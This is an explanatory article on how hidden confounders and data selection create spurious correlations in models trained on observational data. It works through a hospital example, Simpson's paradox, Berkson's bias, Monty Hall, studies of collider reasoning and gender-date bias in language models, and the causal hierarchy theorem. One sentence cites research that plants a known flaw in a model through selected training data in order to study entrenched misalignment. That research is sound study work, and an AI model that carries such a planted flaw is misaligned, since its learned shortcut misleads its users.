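# Spurious correlations from hidden causes in models trained on observational data

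## What does a predictive model learn when a common cause is missing from its data?

A spurious correlation is a statistical association between two variables that does not come from either one affecting the other. For example, ice cream sales and violent crime rise and fall together over the year because hot weather raises both. Statisticians call such a common cause a confounder, or a hidden confounder if the data do not record it. Someone who had only the sales and crime figures would see the association but not its cause. Medicine, economics and the social sciences have long had to deal with hidden confounders because so much of their evidence is observational data, meaning records of what happened when nobody intervened to set the variables of interest.

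Machine learning has the same problem, because its most capable systems begin as predictors of recorded data. A language model is a sequence model, meaning it predicts the next item of a sequence (here a word or part of a word) from the items before it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes the many techniques of modern AI as mostly ways of harnessing the results of one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) used OpenAI's figures for 13 models and found that prediction error on a fixed sample of code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. But lower prediction error does not automatically make a model better at predicting what would happen if somebody acted, and a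 small example shows why.

### A hospital that did not record severity

In a hypothetical hospital, half the patients with some disease have a severe form and half have a mild one. Doctors can tell which form a patient has, and they give a drug to severe cases with probability 0.8 and to mild cases with probability 0.2. Severe cases recover with probability 0.5 with the drug and 0.4 without it, and mild cases with probability 0.9 with the drug and 0.8 without it. The drug therefore raises the probability of recovery by ten percentage points in both groups. However, the hospital's database records only treatment and recovery, not severity.

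For a thousand patients the expected counts are these:

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 200 of 400 recover (50%) | 40 of 100 recover (40%) |
| Mild cases | 90 of 100 recover (90%) | 320 of 400 recover (80%) |
| All patients | 290 of 500 recover (58%) | 360 of 500 recover (72%) |

Only the bottom row reaches the database.

Write U for severity (1 if severe), T for treatment and R for recovery. The conditional probability P(R=1 | T=1) is the share of recoveries among patients who took the drug. Conditioning is a kind of filtering: keep the treated patients, set the others aside, and count. What comes out depends on who remains after the filtering, and here 400 of the 500 treated patients are severe cases. Hence

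P(R=1 | T=1) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.58

P(R=1 | T=0) = 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.72

Patients who took the drug did worse than the others by fourteen points, although the drug did every one of these groups good.

### Why training leads to 0.58

Language models and many other predictors learn by minimising log-loss, also known as cross-entropy (perplexity, the measure in Pachocki's title, is its exponential). The model assigns a probability to each possible next item, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the item that actually came. Suppose that the model outputs q as the chance of recovery for a treated patient. Its average loss over many treated patients is

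L(q) = −0.58 log q − 0.42 log(1 − q)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.58/q = 0.42/(1 − q), so the loss has its only minimum at q = 0.58. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.680 there and 0.713 at q = 0.70, the share of patients who would recover if everyone took the drug. Training would therefore move a model that initially predicted 0.70 toward 0.58.

The same reasoning applies to any set of outcomes. Average log-loss is the sum of two parts. One is the entropy of the outcomes given the inputs, which no model using those inputs can reduce. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the conditional probabilities of the data. In *Shaking the foundations*, a DeepMind report on sequence models that act, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) start from the fact that predicting each item by conditioning on the items before it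 is optimal in expectation under log-loss. Real training only approaches the minimum loss, since data are finite and models have limited capacity.

This result comes from how the hospital assigned the drug, not from the training objective. Minimizing log-loss moves a model toward the conditional probabilities of the process that produced its data, and in this hospital doctors examined each patient before deciding whether to give the drug. If the hospital had assigned the drug by coin toss, the same training would have led to 0.70.

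### Seeing and doing

We need more than probability theory to say exactly what is wrong with using 0.58 to guide treatment. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, observes that the language of probability cannot express the fact that symptoms do not cause diseases. It can express only that the two are dependent. The missing vocabulary consists of diagrams, equations and one new operator.

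A causal diagram has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. The hospital's diagram has arrows from severity to treatment, from severity to recovery, and from treatment to recovery. Most of the diagram's assumptions come from the arrows left out, because omitting an arrow assumes there is no direct influence, while including one only allows for an influence, which may be weak.

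A structural causal model adds equations, one for each variable, that compute the variable from its direct causes and from background noise. For the hospital three lines are enough:

U = 1 if N1 < 0.5

T = 1 if N2 < 0.2 + 0.6U

R = 1 if N3 < 0.8 + 0.1T − 0.4U

N1, N2 and N3 are independent random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and each variable is 0 when its condition fails. Substituting the values of U and T reproduces the probabilities in the table. Severity comes first, then treatment, then recovery, and changing a later variable does not affect the earlier ones.

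An intervention, written do(T=1), sets treatment to 1 from outside. It replaces the second line of the model with T = 1, leaves the other two lines unchanged, and erases the arrow from severity to treatment in the diagram. The probability of recovery in this altered model is P(R=1 | do(T=1)). Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) explain in *The Effects of Interventions*, a textbook chapter, that intervening changes the system, while conditioning only narrows the set of cases we look at. In their ice cream example, closing all of a city's ice cream shops would bring sales to zero but leave the hot weather and the crime rate unchanged.

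In the altered hospital everybody takes the drug, so severe cases recover with probability 0.5 and mild ones with probability 0.9. Half of the patients are severe, so the overall recovery rate is 0.70. If instead nobody takes the drug (T = 0), the rate is 0.60.

### The adjustment formula

Nobody has to run an experiment to get these figures, provided that severity is on record. Two features of the original hospital survive the intervention. The proportion of severe cases remains P(u), because treatment has no effect on severity. The recovery rates P(r | t, u) also remain, because the equation for recovery stays in place. And once the arrow into treatment has gone, treatment carries no information about severity. Put together, these give

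P(r | do(t)) = Σᵤ P(r | t, u) P(u)

This is the back-door adjustment formula. The ordinary conditional probability looks almost the same:

P(r | t) = Σᵤ P(r | t, u) P(u | t)

The adjustment formula and the conditional probability differ only in how they weight the recovery rates. The adjustment formula uses how common severe cases are among all patients, while the conditional probability uses how common severe cases are among patients who got that treatment.

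| | As observed | Under intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Recovery without the drug | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Difference | −0.14 | +0.10 |

The sign reverses because the difference in severity lowers the treated group's recovery rate by more than the drug raises it. The drug adds 0.10. A severe case is 0.4 less likely to recover than a mild one, and the share of severe cases is 0.6 higher among treated patients than among untreated ones, which lowers the treated group's relative recovery rate by 0.24. If the doctors had been less selective and had treated 62.5 per cent of severe cases and 37.5 per cent of mild ones, the two contributions would cancel. Both groups would recover at a rate of 0.65, and the records would show no association between the drug and recovery, even though the drug works.

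Reversals like this one are called Simpson's paradox, and they also occur in real data. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell give an example in which 700 patients choose whether to take a drug. Both men and women recover more often with the drug than without it (93 per cent against 87 for men, 73 against 69 for women), but overall the patients who take it recover less often (78 against 83). This happens because women are more likely to take the drug and less likely to recover with or without it. Adjusting for gender gives recovery rates of 83.2 per cent with the drug and 78.2 without. The counts match those from a real comparison of two kidney stone treatments, in which doctors tended to give the better treatment to patients with large stones.

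If severity is not recorded, the model can adjust for any set of recorded variables that satisfies the back-door criterion. The treatment must not affect any variable in the set, and the set must block every path between treatment and outcome that has an arrow pointing into the treatment. These "back-door" paths produce the spurious part of the association. The hospital example has one, which runs from treatment back to severity and on to recovery. Adjusting for a common cause or an intermediate link in a chain blocks the path it is on, but adjusting for a common effect of two variables opens the path and can create a correlation.

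Adjustment should exclude variables that the treatment affects, because including them can give a wrong answer. In a second version of their drug study, Pearl, Glymour and Jewell use blood pressure at the end of the study as the third variable, and the drug works partly by changing it. The pooled figures give the right answer, and adjusting for blood pressure gives a wrong one. Choosing what to adjust for therefore requires a view about what causes what, and adjusting for every available variable is a mistake.

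None of this can be done with the hospital's database, because the formula needs recovery rates by severity and the database has no severity column. No statistical test on the two existing columns could reveal the omission either, because, as Pearl stresses, statistical methods alone can neither detect nor correct confounding.

### A good forecast and a bad guide

The 0.58 figure is still correct as a prediction. An insurer who knows only that a patient at this hospital has received the drug should put the chance of recovery at 0.58, because about 580 of the next thousand treated patients will recover. An insurer who used the interventional figure would expect 700 recoveries and lose money.

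The predicted recovery rates are misleading when someone uses them to decide about treatment. Under present practice, 650 patients in a thousand recover. A manager who compares the rate of 0.72 without the drug to 0.58 with it, and so withdraws the drug, will expect 720 recoveries and get 600. Giving the drug to everybody would have produced 700. The records are accurate, but they come from a hospital where doctors choose who gets the drug, and the manager used them to predict what would happen once doctors no longer choose.

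Even as a forecast, 0.58 is accurate only while doctors keep choosing whom to treat in the same way. If the hospital starts to treat everyone, recovery among treated patients rises to 0.70, and the old prediction is 12 percentage points too low. Pearl similarly distinguishes standard statistical analysis, which works well while conditions stay the same, from causal analysis, which deals with what happens when they change.

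A figure like 0.58 is called a spurious conditional when someone wants to read it as the drug's effect. The term means a conditional probability that is true of the data but does not reflect an effect of the variable conditioned on.

### More data, larger models

Many people instead use "spurious correlation" to mean a coincidence in a small sample. In all sixteen US presidential elections from 1940 to 2000, the result of one Washington Redskins football game before each election matched whether the president's party kept the White House. The rule then failed in 2004, 2012 and 2016. Searching through many possible patterns with few cases produces such coincidences, and they disappear as new cases are added.

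Adding more cases does not correct the error caused by a hidden confounder. With 100 patients, half of them treated, the estimated difference in recovery will be around −0.14 with a standard error of about 0.09, so roughly one sample in fifteen would show the treated patients ahead by chance. With a million patients, the standard error is about 0.001, so almost every estimate will be close to −0.14, even though the drug's effect is +0.10, and almost no sample will get the sign right. Testing the model on patients it has not seen, the usual protection against coincidences, does not help either, because the new patients come from the same doctors. Pearl compares causal assumptions with the prior beliefs a Bayesian analyst starts from. The influence of prior beliefs on the result tends to fade as data accumulate, but the influence of causal assumptions stays substantial at any sample size.

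A larger model does no better on the same two columns. It can represent more complicated conditional distributions, but this one consists of two numbers, which a very small model can already represent. As loss falls in the way that OpenAI reported and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed, a model gets closer to the conditional distribution of its data, which here is P(r | t) and not P(r | do(t)).

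Different data can help. If the records included the doctors' notes, a capable model might infer severity from a remark about intensive care, and its predictions given the notes would move towards the separate rates for severe and mild cases. A bigger model may well be better at using such clues, so scale can matter. Ortega and colleagues make a similar point about models that act, saying that in many domains the observations are rich enough to reveal the hidden factor, which reduces the problem. How much the notes help depends on what they contain, and they won't help if the doctors judged severity by looking at the patient and wrote nothing about it.

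### Three errors with a family resemblance

People blame hidden causes for several failures that call for different remedies. The manager wrongly predicted an action's effect by using P(r | t) for a decision that depends on P(r | do(t)).

A model that imitates decisions can fail in a different way, by relying on irrelevant cues. Suppose engineers train a model to copy doctors' prescriptions, a method known as behaviour cloning, and the records list each patient's floor. Severe cases are mostly on the third floor, so the floor predicts the prescription well, although no doctor prescribes because of it. The model performs well until the hospital rearranges its wards. The fault is in the input the model relies on, not in an estimate of the drug's effect, which it does not make. This can happen even when the records include severity, if floor and severity nearly always go together.

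A model can also treat its own output as evidence, an error Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion. Suppose a model chooses the treatment without any information about the patient, who is equally likely to have a mild or severe illness. In the records, four in five treated patients were severely ill, because a doctor had examined them before choosing. If the model conditions on its own choice as if such a doctor had made it, it will put the chance of severe illness at 0.8 instead of 0.5, and its later predictions about that patient will inherit the error. Ortega and colleagues distinguish self-delusion from observational confounding. A hidden common cause plays a part in both, but self-delusion begins only when the model acts and then treats its action as evidence about the world.

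## How can selecting data create a correlation that nothing causes?

In the hospital example, severity affected both treatment and recovery, and the database left it out. Two variables can also be correlated in a data set when neither affects the other and they have no common cause. This can happen when a case's chance of entering the data depends on both of them.

A variable that two others affect is called a collider, because their arrows meet there in a causal diagram. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell give the example of a college that awards scholarships for unusual musical talent or very high grades. In the general population the two traits are independent, so you can't predict someone's grades from their lack of musical talent. Among scholarship holders, being unmusical is strong evidence of high grades, since grades are the only other way to qualify.

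### Two coins and a bell

Toss two fair coins a hundred times, and write down the result only when at least one of them lands heads. About 75 results will make the list, split roughly evenly between heads-heads, heads-tails and tails-heads. In the list,

P(second heads | first tails) = 1

P(second heads | first heads) = 1/2

Without the filter, both probabilities would be 1/2. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, each coin averages 2/3 in the list, with variance 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9. Both coins are heads in a third of the entries, so their covariance is 1/3 − (2/3 × 2/3) = −1/9. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives a correlation of −1/2.

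*Paradoxes Galore!*, the sixth chapter of *The Book of Why* (2018) by Pearl and the science writer Dana Mackenzie, uses this experiment as a counterexample to the common cause principle, which the philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed in *The Direction of Time* (published posthumously in 1956). The principle holds that if two variables are correlated, either one causes the other or an earlier third variable causes both. Neither coin affects the other and nothing affects both, yet their results in the list have a correlation of −1/2. Pearl and Mackenzie conclude that Reichenbach overlooked how observations get into the record.

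A defender of Reichenbach could limit the principle to complete sets of events, in which the coins are uncorrelated. That saves the principle but makes it harder to use, because anyone who wants to infer a cause from a correlation must first know that nothing filtered the data. This is hard to tell from the list alone, since it omits the tosses that nobody wrote down.

Pearl, Glymour and Jewell add a bell that rings whenever at least one coin lands heads. Someone who hears the bell should put the chance of heads on the first coin at 2/3. If they then learn that the second coin landed heads, they should lower it to 1/2, because the second coin already accounts for the ringing. This drop is called explaining away.

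Filtering by a consequence of the collider has a similar but weaker effect. Suppose we hear about the bell only from a witness, who reports every ring but also reports a ring half the time when the bell is silent. Among tosses with a reported ring, the first coin has a 4/7 chance of heads, which falls to 1/2 if the second coin landed heads. The correlation between the coins among these tosses is −1/6.

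Selecting data can create a correlation even where no causation is involved. Among the whole numbers from 1 to 100, a fifth of the even numbers are multiples of 5, and so are a fifth of the odd numbers. If we keep only the numbers that are even or multiples of 5, all the remaining odd numbers are multiples of 5, but still only a fifth of the even numbers are. Because such cases occur in mathematics, *Bell Correlations and Selection Bias* (2026) argues that "collider bias" is too narrow a name. It proposes "correlator" for any variable that makes others correlated when it is held fixed.

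### Berkson's hospital patients

In 1946, Joseph Berkson, a biostatistician at the Mayo Clinic, pointed out that two diseases unrelated in the general population can be associated among hospital patients, because both affect who is admitted.

The direction of the association depends on how hospitals admit people. In a hypothetical town of 10,000 people, 1,000 have disease A and 1,000 have disease B, independently, so 100 have both. One hospital admits half of the people who have at least one of the diseases and 1 per cent of everyone else. A second hospital admits half of the people who have both diseases and 1 per cent of everyone else.

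| Share who have disease B | Whole town | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with disease A | 10% | 50 of 500 (10%) | 50 of 59 (85%) |
| People without disease A | 10% | 450 of 531 (85%) | 9 of 90 (10%) |

Two diseases that are unrelated in the general population can be correlated among hospital patients. If a hospital admits anyone who has either disease, patients with one are less likely to have the other, so each disease seems to protect against the other. If having both diseases raises the chance of admission but having only one does not, patients with one are more likely to have the other, so each seems to cause the other.

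A short formula covers both hospitals. Write s(a, b) for the probability that a person enters the data, where a and b are 1 if the person has the disease and 0 if not. When the diseases are independent in the population, their frequencies cancel, and the odds ratio among the selected people is

s(1,1) × s(0,0) / (s(1,0) × s(0,1))

A value of 1 means no association. The value is 0.02 for the first hospital and 50 for the second. Selection that depends on both variables creates no correlation if s(a, b) is a factor for A times a factor for B.

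According to Pearl and Mackenzie, epidemiologists long refused to believe that selection creates such correlations in practice. In 1979 David Sackett of McMaster University provided some evidence that it does. About 7.5 per cent of people in the general population had a bone disease, whether or not they had a respiratory disease, but among hospital patients with respiratory disease, 25 per cent did. Sackett conceded that confounders might also have contributed, so the data do not isolate the effect of admission.

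### Monty Hall

In September 1990 the magazine columnist Marilyn vos Savant answered a reader's question about a television game show. A player picks one of three doors, knowing that one hides a car and the others hide goats. The host, Monty Hall, knows where the car is. He opens one of the other two doors, always revealing a goat, and offers the player the remaining door. Vos Savant wrote that switching doubles the chance of winning, from 1/3 to 2/3. She received more than 10,000 letters in response. Most of the writers disagreed with her, and many said they had doctorates in mathematics or statistics.

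Suppose the player picks Door 1 and the host opens Door 3. If the car is behind Door 1, the host could have opened either of the other doors, so the probability that he opens Door 3 is 1/2 (assuming he has no preference). If the car is behind Door 2, he has to open Door 3, so the probability is 1. If it is behind Door 3, the probability is 0. The three locations were equally likely at the start, so their probabilities are now in the ratio 1/2 to 1 to 0, which gives Door 1 a chance of 1/3 and Door 2 a chance of 2/3.

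In the Monty Hall problem, the door the host opens is a collider, because the host has to avoid both the player's door and the car. The player's choice and the car's location are independent across all rounds. But in rounds where the host opens Door 3, the car is twice as likely to be behind the other unopened door as behind the player's. If players pick at random, the correlation between choice and location in those rounds is −1/3.

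Pearl and Mackenzie compare this with a made-up game, *Let's Fake a Deal*, in which the host opens one of the other two doors at random and may reveal the car by accident. The player again picks Door 1, and the host opens Door 3 and reveals a goat. The host had a probability of 1/2 of opening Door 3 wherever the car was, so Doors 1 and 2 are equally likely to have the car and switching gains nothing. The player sees the same events in both games, but the right conclusion depends on how the host chose the door, which a record of a single round does not show.

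### Why the answer is hard to believe

Even the mathematician Paul Erdős rejected vos Savant's answer until a computer simulation convinced him. Pearl and Mackenzie agree with the statistician Persi Diaconis that human brains are poorly wired for probability problems, but they attribute the mistake to brains being wired for causal ones. People expect every dependence to have a mechanism, with either one thing affecting the other or something affecting both. The player's choice has no such link to the car, so a dependence between them seems to require telepathy.

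This explains why people resist the right answer but does not by itself predict which wrong answer they will give. Most say the two unopened doors are equally likely to hide the car. Burns (2017) tested two possible reasons in *Equiprobability principle or "no change" principle?*, using a version in which Doors A, B and C hid the car 30, 60 and 10 per cent of the time. Every student started with Door A. The host then left either Door B or Door C closed, and the students estimated their chance of winning if they switched.

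A student who thinks any two remaining options must be equally likely would answer 50 per cent. A student who thinks the host's action has changed nothing would keep the old odds, which give 67 per cent for Door B or 25 per cent for Door C. Such a student might also repeat the original 60 or 10 per cent. The correct answers are 80 per cent for Door B and 40 per cent for Door C. Of 266 students, 14 per cent gave the equal-chances answer and 51 per cent gave one consistent with "no change". Only four were right.

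The result fits Pearl's account, since people who see no link between the host's choice and the car have no reason to revise their odds. It also fits rival accounts. *Likelihood neglect bias and the mental simulations approach* attributes the error to people overlooking how probable the host's action was under each hypothesis. Someone who skipped that step would also answer "no change", even with no causal expectations. Alvarado (2024), in *What's So Hard about the Monty Hall Problem?*, blames the teaching of probability, which often plays down the concept of dependence. Burns's experiment is evidence against the idea that people simply apply a rule of equal chances, but it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

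### How people and language models judge colliders

Other experiments have given people collider problems in a plainer form. Rehder and Waldmann told 48 New York University undergraduates about two causes that can each produce the same effect. In one story, high urbanisation and low interest in religion each cause high socio-economic mobility. The students made eleven kinds of judgment, rating from 0 to 100 how likely one variable was, given the others. Dettki, Lake and colleagues gave the same judgments to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini Pro in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025).

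A reasoner who follows the causal diagram should not change the estimate of one cause after learning that the other is present, unless the effect is known to be present too. In that case the estimate should fall, as with the coins and the bell. The students treated the two causes as positively related even without information about the effect, and when the effect was present, they lowered their estimates less than they should have.

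GPT-4o explained away most strongly, followed by Claude and then the students. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro wrongly judged that the presence of one cause made the other more likely. They also violated the independence of the causes more than the students did, while Claude violated it least. Dettki and colleagues fitted a causal model with the collider structure to each set of answers. The fitted model's predictions correlated with the answers at about 0.89 for Claude, 0.88 for GPT-4o, 0.78 for the students, 0.73 for GPT-3.5 and 0.67 for Gemini Pro.

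With newer models the gap between people and machines has widened. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, tested more than 20 models on the same tasks. They measured explaining away as

P(C₁=1 | E=1, C₂=0) − P(C₁=1 | E=1, C₂=1)

where C₁ and C₂ are the causes and E is the effect. For the coins and the bell this difference is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. The students' value was about 0.1, and most models' values were much higher. Most models also kept the two causes independent. Irrelevant text in the prompt weakened explaining away in many of them, and asking them to reason step by step largely restored it. Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed across the eight test conditions.

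The students' low value need not be a mistake. The stories gave no probabilities, so there was no single correct number, and the students may have allowed for causes the stories left out. Suppose someone thinks each cause is present half the time and works half the time, and that other factors produce the effect half the time anyway. That person's explaining-away value should be only 0.06. Dettki, Wu and Rehder found that people left more room for unmentioned factors than most models did, and they note that the prompts never specified whether to consider such factors. Weak explaining away is therefore uncertain evidence that people reject correlations without a mechanism. The belief that independent causes go together is closer to what Pearl describes, because people seem to assume a link that nobody mentioned.

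### What a model learns from selected data

A model that solves such puzzles can still have learned spurious correlations from its training data. The puzzles describe the collider in the prompt, but when selection happens during data collection, the model learns the resulting correlation from text that may never mention the selection.

Let S = 1 mean that a case entered the training data. Someone may want a model to learn P(Y | X), but the model sees only selected cases and therefore learns P(Y | X, S=1). Bayes' rule connects the two:

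P(y | x, S=1) = P(y | x) × P(S=1 | x, y) / P(S=1 | x)

In the coin example, x is tails on the first coin and y is heads on the second. The true probability of y given x is 1/2. A tails-heads result always enters the list, while a result with tails first enters half the time, so the model learns a probability of 1/2 × 1 / (1/2) = 1.

The fraction equals 1 when the chance of entry, given x, does not depend on y. A database with too many severe cases can therefore still give the right recovery rate for severe cases, as long as it records severity and patients do not enter or drop out because of how they fared. Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl proved in 2014 that P(Y | X) can be recovered from the selected data alone only if selection is independent of Y given X in the causal diagram. Otherwise the analyst needs outside data or further assumptions.

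Researchers sometimes select data like this on purpose. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) produces a model with a known flaw by starting from restaurant reviews and keeping only the positive ones that mention ambiance and the negative ones that do not. The word "ambiance" and a positive verdict therefore always occur together in the 4,038 training examples, and the model learns to predict one from the other. The 4,279 test reviews break this pattern. Training only on successful attempts is also a form of selection, and it can create correlations among the several things that success usually depends on.

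### Pronouns, dates and places

Nobody knows the selection rule for ordinary training data, so a researcher has to guess one and look for its effects. McMilin (2022), in *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models*, did this for gender. Women and men have existed in roughly equal numbers at every date and in every country, so gender is close to independent of date and country. But people usually need some access to resources to become notable enough for a Wikipedia biography, and that access has depended on gender more in some periods and places than in others. Access is then a collider, and entry into Wikipedia is a consequence of it, just as the witness's report is a consequence of the bell.

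McMilin tested BERT large and RoBERTa large, two models from 2018 and 2019 that learned by filling in blanked-out words in text that included Wikipedia. Each test sentence had a blank in place of the pronoun and no clue to gender, as in "In 1953, ___ was a teenager." McMilin varied the date from 1801 to 2011, or replaced it with one of twenty countries, the ten lowest and ten highest in the World Economic Forum's gender gap ranking. For each sentence, McMilin totaled the probability of male or female words among the model's top five guesses.

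If the models had learned only that men and women exist in equal numbers, dates and countries would make no difference. In fact the probability of a female word rose with later dates and with higher-ranked countries:

| Correlation with the probability of a female word | BERT large | RoBERTa large |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Country, by gender gap rank | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Reddit forum, by share of women commenting | 0.05 | 0.34 |

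The Reddit row served as a rough control. Unlike BERT's, RoBERTa's training data included web pages that Reddit users had recommended, and only RoBERTa showed much of a link. McMilin warns that some forum names may themselves be gendered and that this comparison needs more robust testing. The coefficients also assume a straight-line relationship and use each item's position in the list, so they are only suitable for comparing models on the same list.

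These results fit the selection hypothesis but do not establish it, because McMilin could not observe how people came to be included in the data. An early date might also lead a model to predict "he" because older English used "he" for a person of unknown sex. That would explain the results for dates better than those for countries. Whatever the cause, the learned probabilities may predict well who appears in Wikipedia but estimate poorly who was alive, just as 0.58 was right for the insurer but wrong for the manager.

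*Selection Induced Collider Bias* (McMilin, 2022) explains why the pronoun should vary with the date. Let X be the sentence, Y the pronoun, G gender and W the date or place, with S=1 for selected cases. The model has learned P(Y | X, S=1), which is close to P(G | X, S=1) because the pronoun stands in for gender. Selection depends on both W and G, which makes them dependent among the selected cases, so W carries information about gender. When the rest of the sentence carries none, what remains is close to P(G | W). By this approximate argument, the correlation should appear in such sentences. On 3,000 test sentences, the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa showed effects of similar size.

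### Tests on later models

McMilin (2022), in *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks*, later extended the tests to models as recent as GPT-4 Turbo Preview, accessed in February 2024. The paper begins with a simulation in which W and G are independent random numbers, and a case enters the data only if their sum, plus some noise, is high. About 5 per cent of cases enter, and among them W and G are correlated. If X depends only on W and Y only on G, selection makes X and Y correlated too. If X also depends on G and directly affects Y, the same selection barely changes the relationship between X and Y, because their real relationship is much stronger than the one selection creates.

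Across language models that differed in size by a factor of more than 1,000, the number of parameters had relatively little effect on the correlation between gender and date. Later fine-tuning on example answers and human ratings appeared to matter more. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025) also treats selection as a source of lasting bias. In its causal diagram, selection in the pretraining data links the events in a prompt to the answer. The trained model retains this link, which acts like a hidden confounder in later tasks.

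McMilin used the correlation to detect when a sentence leaves a pronoun undetermined, rather than trying to remove it, which the 2014 theorem rules out without further data or assumptions. The method adds an early date to a sentence, then a late one, and checks whether the predicted pronoun probabilities change. In "The doctor told the man that ___ would be at risk without the vaccination", the text determines the pronoun, so the date should make no difference. If "the patient" replaces "the man", the text no longer determines the pronoun, and the date should matter.

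On sentences like these from the Winogender benchmark, the detector averaged about 84 per cent accuracy over the two kinds of sentence with RoBERTa large and 85 per cent with one version of GPT-3.5. Its accuracy was only 62 per cent with GPT-4 and 70 per cent with GPT-4 Turbo Preview, where guessing would get 50 per cent. On a simplified set with one person per sentence, it reached 86 per cent with GPT-4 Turbo Preview. McMilin suggests that the later models may have been trained on the well-known benchmark, which would have weakened the link between gender and date.

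## What can observation alone establish about cause and effect?

The manager was wrong to withdraw the drug, and made the mistake because the hospital's database did not record severity. Even a more careful analyst could not have found the mistake in that database, because a hospital where withdrawing the drug was right could have produced the same records.

### A second hospital with the same records

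In the second hospital no hidden cause is at work. Doctors toss a coin to decide who gets the drug, and the drug does harm:

T = 1 if N2 < 0.5

R = 1 if N3 < 0.72 − 0.14T

Out of a thousand patients, 500 take the drug and 290 of them recover, while 360 of the other 500 recover. These figures are identical to the first hospital's, but here nothing affects both treatment and recovery, so intervening gives the same recovery rates as conditioning.

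| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery among treated patients, in the records | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Recovery among untreated patients, in the records | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Recovery if everyone took the drug | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Recovery if nobody took it | 0.60 | 0.72 |

The first hospital should treat everyone and the second should treat no one. Any given set of records is as likely at one hospital as at the other, so someone who starts with even odds between them will still have even odds after seeing the records of a million patients. A third hospital, where the drug does nothing, also fits the records. Its doctors choose whom to treat in the same way as the first hospital's doctors, and severe cases recover 53.3 per cent of the time and mild ones 76.7 per cent, with or without treatment.

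### Three levels of question

Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels, which he calls the ladder of causation. The lowest is association, P(y | x). His example in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) is that a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. The next level is intervention, P(y | do(x)). The highest is the counterfactual, which asks what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, given what did happen.

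Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, borrow an example that shows how the upper two levels differ. Someone is offered $10,000 for correctly predicting a coin flip, guesses heads, and loses. Both guesses were equally likely to win, so the average effect of choosing one over the other is zero. But given that the coin landed tails, guessing tails would have won $10,000.

Most machine learning belongs to the lowest level. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places supervised and unsupervised learning there. It places multi-armed bandits, in which a learner chooses actions and observes the results, at the level of intervention.

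### The causal hierarchy theorem

The two hospitals are an example of a general result, the causal hierarchy theorem, which Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. It covers all structural causal models over a given finite set of observed variables, including models with hidden common causes. For a given model, a higher level "collapses" to a lower one if every model that matches all its lower-level probabilities also matches all its higher-level ones. According to the theorem, the models for which any level collapses have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being one of them.

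Every causal model has an alternative that gives the same observational probabilities but predicts different effects of interventions. If some variables affect others in the original model, the alternative can replace those effects with a single hidden common cause. If no variable affects any other, the alternative can add an effect that doesn't change the observational probabilities.

Bareinboim and colleagues give an example of such an invisible effect, retold here with two hidden traits. Each trait occurs independently in half of all patients. Patients with the first trait recover with or without treatment. Doctors give a drug only to patients who have both traits or neither, so half the treated patients recover and so do half the untreated ones. But the drug would cure patients who have only the second trait, who never get it. Giving it to everyone would raise the recovery rate from 1/2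 to 3/4.

Similarly, experiments don't always settle counterfactuals, such as whether a patient who died would have survived under a different treatment. If 10 per cent of patients die in each arm of a randomised trial, the drug may do nothing to anyone, or it may save a tenth of patients and kill another tenth. But some experiments do settle them. For example, if a lamp is on exactly when its switch is on, experiments with the switch settle every counterfactual about the lamp.

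The theorem therefore rules out any general method for computing the effects of interventions from observational probabilities alone. Causal inference from observational data remains possible, as Bareinboim and colleagues stress, because an assumption can exclude the rival models. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) describes causal assumptions as restrictions on the set of models under consideration. The knowledge missing from the data can come from an experiment or an assumption. Text may report both, which is why Pearl later revised his view of models trained on text.

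In some restricted settings, observation is enough to answer causal questions. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) finds that the observational, interventional and counterfactual levels coincide for a language model's own outputs when conditioning only on the root variable, which has no causes within the causal model. This result applies to how the language model produces text, not to the world the text describes.

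### How far the records narrow the answer

Even without a causal diagram, the hospital's records limit what the recovery rate could be if every patient took the drug. Half of the patients took it and 58 per cent of them recovered, which is 29 per cent of all patients. The records don't show how many of the other half would have recovered with the drug. The overall rate would be 29 per cent if none of them would have, and 79 per cent if all of them would have. By the same reasoning, the recovery rate if no one took the drug would be between 36 and 86 per cent.

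In general,

P(r, t) ≤ P(r | do(t)) ≤ 1 − P(not r, t)

*Personalized Decision Making under Concurrent-Controlled RCT Data* (Mueller and Pearl, 2023) takes these bounds from Tian and Pearl (2000). The bounds need one modest assumption, that patients who chose the drug would have fared the same if someone had assigned it to them.

The drug's effect can therefore be anything from 0.29 − 0.86 = −0.57 to 0.79 − 0.36 = +0.43. Mueller and Pearl point out that this range always has a width of 1, half its width with no data. It also always includes zero, so even a very strong association does not show whether a treatment helps or harms.

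Weak background knowledge narrows the range further. If the patients who took the drug were on average no healthier than the rest, and so would have done no better than the others under either treatment, the effect cannot be below −0.14. If the drug never harms anyone, the effect cannot be below zero.

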